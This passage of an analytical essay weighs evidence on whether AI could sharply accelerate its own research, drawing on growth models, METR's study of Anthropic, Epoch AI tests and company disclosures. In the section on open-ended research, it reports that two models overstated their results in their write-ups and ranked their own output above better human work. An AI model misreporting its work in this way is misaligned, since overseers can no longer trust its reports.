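Davidson and colleagues describe an escape from bottlenecks that depends on how fast AI takes over new tasks, and Tadepalli's second condition gives one measure of how fast is enough. With each doubling of the research done so far, the human share of tasks has to shrink by at least 24 per cent if σ is 0.61, and by at least half if σ is zero. His central estimate is that the share has recently shrunk by about 60 per cent per doubling, which is enough in either case.

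The forecasts differ largely because they make different assumptions about the speed of automation. Davidson and colleagues get their six-year explosion by assuming that software research is fully automated, which leaves no weak links in that sector. Jones and Tonetti base the speed on decades of historical data, and their explosion takes about 40 years even if every machine improves as computers do. Both models contain a feedback loop in which ideas speed up automation, so a sceptic has to claim either that automation will slow as it reaches the hardest tasks or that at least one task will always need humans. Chan and colleagues call the evidence indirect, because nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how tightly those tasks would constrain research.

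METR's newest measurements support the proponents' view. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They have risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models, measured on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

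With the faster trend, Tadepalli's formula gives capability returns of about 4.1 instead of 3.45. This would hardly change the share of simulations that end in an explosion, because efficiency is usually the tighter limit. Knowing the exact rate of horizon growth would remove almost none of the uncertainty. The trend matters more to the question of whether work without automatic checks follows the same path.

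### Open-ended research

In the best direct test so far, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method to rival a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

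This test is severe because researchers publish the methods that work, and a method good enough to serve as a benchmark has probably beaten many others that people tried and dropped. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short of it. The nine agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment did far better than people, but they were compared with methods that two researchers had tuned for a week. Still, a software intelligence explosion needs AI to find the good methods too, and achieving 15 per cent of what one such method achieved is far short of that.

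Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. We can't estimate how often agents would fail from only two questions, judged by people who already had their own answers. The study does show the division of labour that the task model assumes, in which AI does the engineering and people judge the results.

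*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found a similar division in Epoch AI's own work. Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks drawn from that work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They did best at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

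The models also ranked their own output above better human work. If AI could recognise good research, a company could generate thousands of mostly mediocre papers and keep the few excellent ones without human help. A model that ranks its own work above something better would throw out some of the excellent ones, so people would still have to select the papers.

An experienced person can pick out the key finding in a set of results in minutes or hours, well within the 27-hour horizon. If models fail at this while succeeding at much longer programming jobs, then length is a poor measure of difficulty, and the assumption behind Tadepalli's capability estimate is wrong for some of the tasks that matter most. There may be few such tasks. If they made up 10 per cent of research and still had to be done by people, the ceiling would be between 10 and 100 times today's effort with σ at 0.5, which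 leaves room for a very large speed-up. With σ at 0.3, and if not all staff can become good judges of research, the ceiling could be as low as three times today's effort.

There is also evidence that AI systems could acquire research judgement. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems sometimes predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would work, or which next step was worth taking. An automated system has produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. However, Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. By some tentative extrapolations, AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

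For the population model, the tests of open-ended work matter more than an average score across all tasks. A model that succeeds at 95 per cent of tasks and one that succeeds at 99 per cent may look nearly alike on a benchmark, but if σ is 0.5 and staff do not move to other tasks, the second allows five times as much research. Companies could help by publishing which kinds of task still need a person. Anthropic has sorted its model development work into 378 categories and rated how far it has automated each one, but Tadepalli could not use the ratings because only totals are public.

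### Data that extra researchers cannot supply

An AI system that could do every research task would still need data to learn from. Language models have learned mostly from internet text, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection in which the supply of this text grows too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Models also learn from experts' demonstrations of tasks, but experts may have little to show a system that already outperforms them.

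Cunningham and colleagues include data in the step of the loop where algorithms and training compute produce a more capable model. If data is a strong complement to the other two, better algorithms add less and less to capability, and the loop weakens no matter how many AI researchers there are. As with experiments, the question is whether better software can make up for a scarce input. Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most progress in algorithms is "data-augmenting", which means that it has the same effect as having more data, even if the supply of text is fixed. People become competent researchers after reading a tiny fraction of what a language model reads, so there is probably a lot of room for models to learn more from the same text.

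Developers have also found a way to make new data. In mathematics and coding, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training reinforces whatever led to the correct ones. This method needs compute instead of more text, so during an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips, it would compete with AI researchers and experiments for those chips.

AI research suits this method better than most fields because an agent can change a training program, run it on a small model and see within minutes or hours whether the change helped. But an agent that chooses a research direction may not learn for a year whether the choice was good, and then it has only one example to learn from. This may partly explain why models do better at checkable engineering than at choosing what to work on. Adding more AI researchers would not shorten the year, though they could try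 many directions at once if the company had enough chips.

Other sciences need data from the physical world. As Benjamin Jones describes it, developing a new cancer drug means finding the mutation and the structure of the protein involved, finding a compound that blocks the protein, and testing that compound in cells, animals and people. Each step may need instruments, materials and time, and the results are often noisy. Chan and colleagues expect biology to depend more on such slow and costly feedback. Benjamin Jones expects only modest acceleration wherever experiments are a large share of the work, even with superintelligent AI.

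Progress could therefore become very fast in AI research and stay much slower elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from the "broad" ones that most of the economy needs. They see a real possibility that narrow capabilities alone could accelerate in a self-sustaining way. Chan and colleagues note that superhuman ability confined to a few fields, such as mathematics and computer security, would give society more time to respond. Charles Jones is less reassured by weak links, because they limit the benefits of AI but offer less protection against attacks. A finished product needs every link to work, while an attacker needs to break only one. AI that was superhuman at software engineering could help someone cause great harm by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory.

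## How much faster AI research has become so far

Forecasting from a headcount of AI researchers requires guessing how much each one adds, how many can usefully work at once and which tasks they can do. It may be easier to measure how much research speeds up when AI improves, without counting researchers. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues worked out how large this effect must be for progress to keep accelerating by itself. The first detailed outside study of one company's research pace came out in November.

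### Three links in a loop

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and extra research effort improves the software. With staff and chips fixed, progress accelerates only if a gain in software comes back round the loop as a bigger one. The condition is

r × e_R × e_C > 1

The first term, r, is the returns to research, with research effort R (staff, AI researchers and experiments combined) in place of labour. If r is 1, a laboratory that doubles its research effort ends up with twice the software efficiency it would otherwise have had. The second term, e_R, is the percentage rise in research effort when AI capability, C, rises by 1 per cent. The third, e_C, is the percentage rise in capability when software efficiency rises by 1 per cent.

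The headcount model assumes that the last two terms multiply to 1. If AI does all the research and there are ZA/c AI researchers, then 1 per cent more software efficiency brings 1 per cent more research effort, and the condition simplifies to r > 1. Cunningham and colleagues instead treat both terms as quantities to measure. This avoids the dispute about whether the millionth copy is worth as much as the first, because e_R includes whatever better AI adds, which could be nothing.

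### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. They take software efficiency to triple every year, and staff and experiment compute have each also grown about threefold a year, so their estimate of r is 1. They estimate e_C at about 6.5 by comparing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the compute used to train them. They have almost no evidence on e_R, so they calculate how large it would have to be, which is 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

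The condition is met if one more point on the index raises research productivity by about 15 per cent. Anthropic would have met it if the one-point step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by that much.

Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Later, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the 15 per cent threshold, which would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

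The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and they note that staff are only one input to research. If labour has a third of the weight among those inputs, as OpenAI's spending suggests, making staff four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, which is about 3 per cent a point.

But an average can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight the whole fourfold gain, the recent return would be about 19 per cent a point, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to grow, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

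The threshold depends on which estimate of software progress goes into r. Cunningham and colleagues list five estimates, and the table gives the e_R that each would require if research effort tripled each year and e_C stayed at 6.5.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | e_R needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Main training run, small scale | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 2.5-fold | Main training run, largest scale | 0.83 | 0.18 |
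| 3-fold | Main training run, the figure in the calibration | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 3.5-fold | All software, 2025 estimate | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| 10-fold | All software, 2026 estimate | 2.1 | 0.07 |

A return of 9 per cent a point would already be enough with the highest estimate, but AI would have to be nearly five times as useful with the lowest. The value of 6.5 for e_C is also uncertain. It assumes that better software raises capability exactly as extra training compute does, which is doubtful if the best methods work only at large scale.

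The formula for r also assumes that research effort grows steadily, which may no longer be true. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at no more than 1 per cent. Growth that fast cannot continue, but it makes figures from 2024 a poor guide to how quickly research effort is growing now.

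### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the METR team came to believe Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It saw scores for unreleased models, compute records, staff numbers and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

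The published evidence is mostly scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. These scores rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing them gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the measured acceleration did not happen, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

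METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, not by making discoveries on its own. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it has little confidence in this finding.

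Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

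If training compute grew no faster than before, software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to compute. On that split, if overall progress became twice as fast, software progress became three times as fast, and the range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speedup becomes 1.6 to 5 for software.

This much acceleration does not show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's staff and chips were also growing. Suppose the product of the three terms is 0.57, as a return of 9 per cent a point implies. Each gain in software then leads to another 0.57 times as large, and so on. If staff and chips keep growing as before, software progress gradually settles at 1/(1−0.57), or about 2.3 times the pace it would have without AI's help. A product of 0.67 would make it three times as fast, and a product of 0.9 ten times.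 METR's result is therefore consistent with a product still below 1, the threshold at which the loop would sustain itself. Close to that threshold, a small increase in what AI adds would speed up progress a great deal.

The comparison may also overstate the speed-up. METR mentions reasons to think that Anthropic's progress was unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, the baseline period. Capabilities have sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when people still did almost all of the research. It suspects that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

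Cunningham and colleagues describe how an acceleration on checkable tasks might turn out to be a temporary "growth spurt". If training needs two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double. METR's figures could reflect such a spurt, since the index consists largely of tasks with clear answers, and one year of faster-rising scores is not enough to rule it out.

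### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of capability gains. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version of the document was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

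On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the filing was about the company's direction, while the system card was about a single model.

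The filing adds little evidence to METR's study, because it is partly a prediction and the difference between 1.9 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. Anthropic's threshold also differs from the condition r × e_R × e_C > 1, because a company could double its pace once and then continue at the new pace for years.

### Code, opinions and progress

Other measures of what AI does for research give very different numbers.

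| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits to over 80 per cent | January 2025 to May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI did with only high-level supervision | 1 to 26 per cent | March to August 2026 |
| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds a day | About 8-fold | 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Technical workers' estimates of their own gain | 1.4- to 2-fold | Early 2026 |
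| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own gain | About 4-fold | April 2026 |
| Anthropic staff's estimates with the best internal model | About 12-fold | October 2026 |
| Pace of progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic | About 2-fold | October 2026, against March 2024 to October 2025 |

The first two figures, which Chan and colleagues report, measure the share of the work that AI does. AI could write 80 per cent of a company's code without speeding anything up, if the staff spent as long checking the code as they used to spend writing it. The rise to 26 per cent is better evidence of a speed-up, because light supervision leaves people free to do other work. But a laboratory will probably hand over its easiest work first, so that quarter may include much less than a quarter of the important work.

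The eightfold rise in code does not necessarily mean that more research is getting done. If each line is as good and as concise as before, all of the standard economic models that Kwa (2026) tried give a researcher more than twice the output from coding agents alone. He stresses that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and σ is 1, eight times as much code leads to 2.8 times as much research. If coding took only a quarter, it leads to 1.7 times as much. One reader of Kwa's note objected that easier coding might let a team test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

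Self-reports of productivity gains from AI have been unreliable. The technical workers' estimates in the table come from a survey in which METR (2026) asked how much AI raised the value of their work. They estimated 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and predicted 2.5-fold for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, perhaps because they knew that people in earlier studies had misjudged their gains. A METR trial in 2025 had found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. METR (2026) reported in February that a follow-up, which recruited 57 programmers, was inconclusive because the speed-up might be much higher among the people and tasks missing from the trial.

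METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, concluded that the company's staff survey gave little information about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on Slack, which METR treats as very weak evidence. A twelvefold gain over 16 points of the index would almost exactly reach Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, but the staff were presumably using a model that scored well above Opus 4.8, which would lower the gain per point. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from early 2026, estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic had sped up only about 1.6-fold.

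Even accurate reports of individual gains would overstate the effect on a company's progress. Suppose AI makes coding 12 times as fast and coding takes half of a researcher's time. By Amdahl's law, the researcher works about 1.85 times as fast overall. If labour has a third of the weight in research and σ is 1, research effort rises by a factor of 1.23. If software accounts for half of all AI progress, and the pace of discovery rises in proportion to effort, AI progress speeds up by about a tenth.

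METR's estimate of the speed-up is much larger than that. If it is right, either AI must already be helping with much more than coding, or researchers must matter more relative to experiments than laboratories' spending suggests. Otherwise, AI caused much less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

### A large headcount and a modest speed-up

If a leading company could already run millions of full researchers, the population model would predict a far larger speedup than the one seen so far. Going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million with λ at 0.5 should make discovery 100 times as fast, but Anthropic's software progress is perhaps three times as fast.

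This does not refute the model, which applies only once AI can do all of the research work. Today's systems cannot fully replace researchers. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Companies also use only some of their AI copies for research.

The task model from the previous section gives a better comparison. If AI has taken over 26 per cent of research tasks and σ is 0.5, unlimited AI labour on those tasks raises research effort by a factor of 1.35 if the staff stay in their old jobs, or by 1.8 if they all move to the remaining tasks. AI help with the tasks that people still do would raise it further, so a speed-up of two or three times is about what one would expect at this stage, whatever the headcount.

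The present figures are also about what one would expect if experiments were the limit, so they cannot show which side is right, though later figures might. With the same σ, AI that did 90 per cent of the tasks would multiply research effort by 10 to 100. If Anthropic reached that share and its progress were still only two or three times as fast as before, something other than research labour would have to be limiting it.

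### The figures companies could publish

The most useful missing data is the split of a laboratory's research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. This split would show roughly how much a little more of each input is worth. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what laboratories spend on running AI researchers.

The split would also give a second estimate of e_R. In the formula that multiplies inference compute by capability raised to the power γ, e_R equals γ times the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, e_R would reach the threshold of 0.15 only if that share were at least half. Even the 9 per cent return would imply a share of 29 to 58 per cent, whereas AI 2027 forecasts that AI researchers will use only 5 to 10 per cent of a leading company's compute. The fourfold gain that staff reported is probably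 too high, or the estimates of γ, which come from older models, are too low.

Other figures would narrow the remaining terms.

| Missing figure | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Research spending each year, with an index of input prices | Growth of research effort, and so r |
| Staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers | Growth of research labour |
| Compute used to train models since 2024 | Growth of software efficiency, and so r |
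| Software efficiency at several sizes of training run | e_C, without assuming that software acts like compute |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | e_R, directly |

Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling either input alone helped little but doubling both helped a lot, the inputs would be strong complements. The answers would have the same weaknesses as other self-reports, but no one has collected even these. A trial that gave some teams a more capable model than others would measure e_R much better.

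A few companies have begun to release data. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its own pace. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has disclosed how the perplexity of its models after their main training run has improved over time, and has asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The improvement reflects both better software and more compute, so the data would be much more useful for estimating r if OpenAI also published the training compute.

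Companies have a commercial reason to keep most of these numbers private, and McCandlish's worry about helping rivals go faster is also a safety reason. Chan and colleagues propose requiring companies to give standard indicators to governments and independent auditors, including how they divide research spending and what share of research contributions AI makes. They point out that current reporting rules either do not properly cover AI that companies use internally or do not specify which indicators to report. The public could not check figures reported confidentially, but governments and auditors could use them to compare laboratories, which was not possible with METR's study of a single company.
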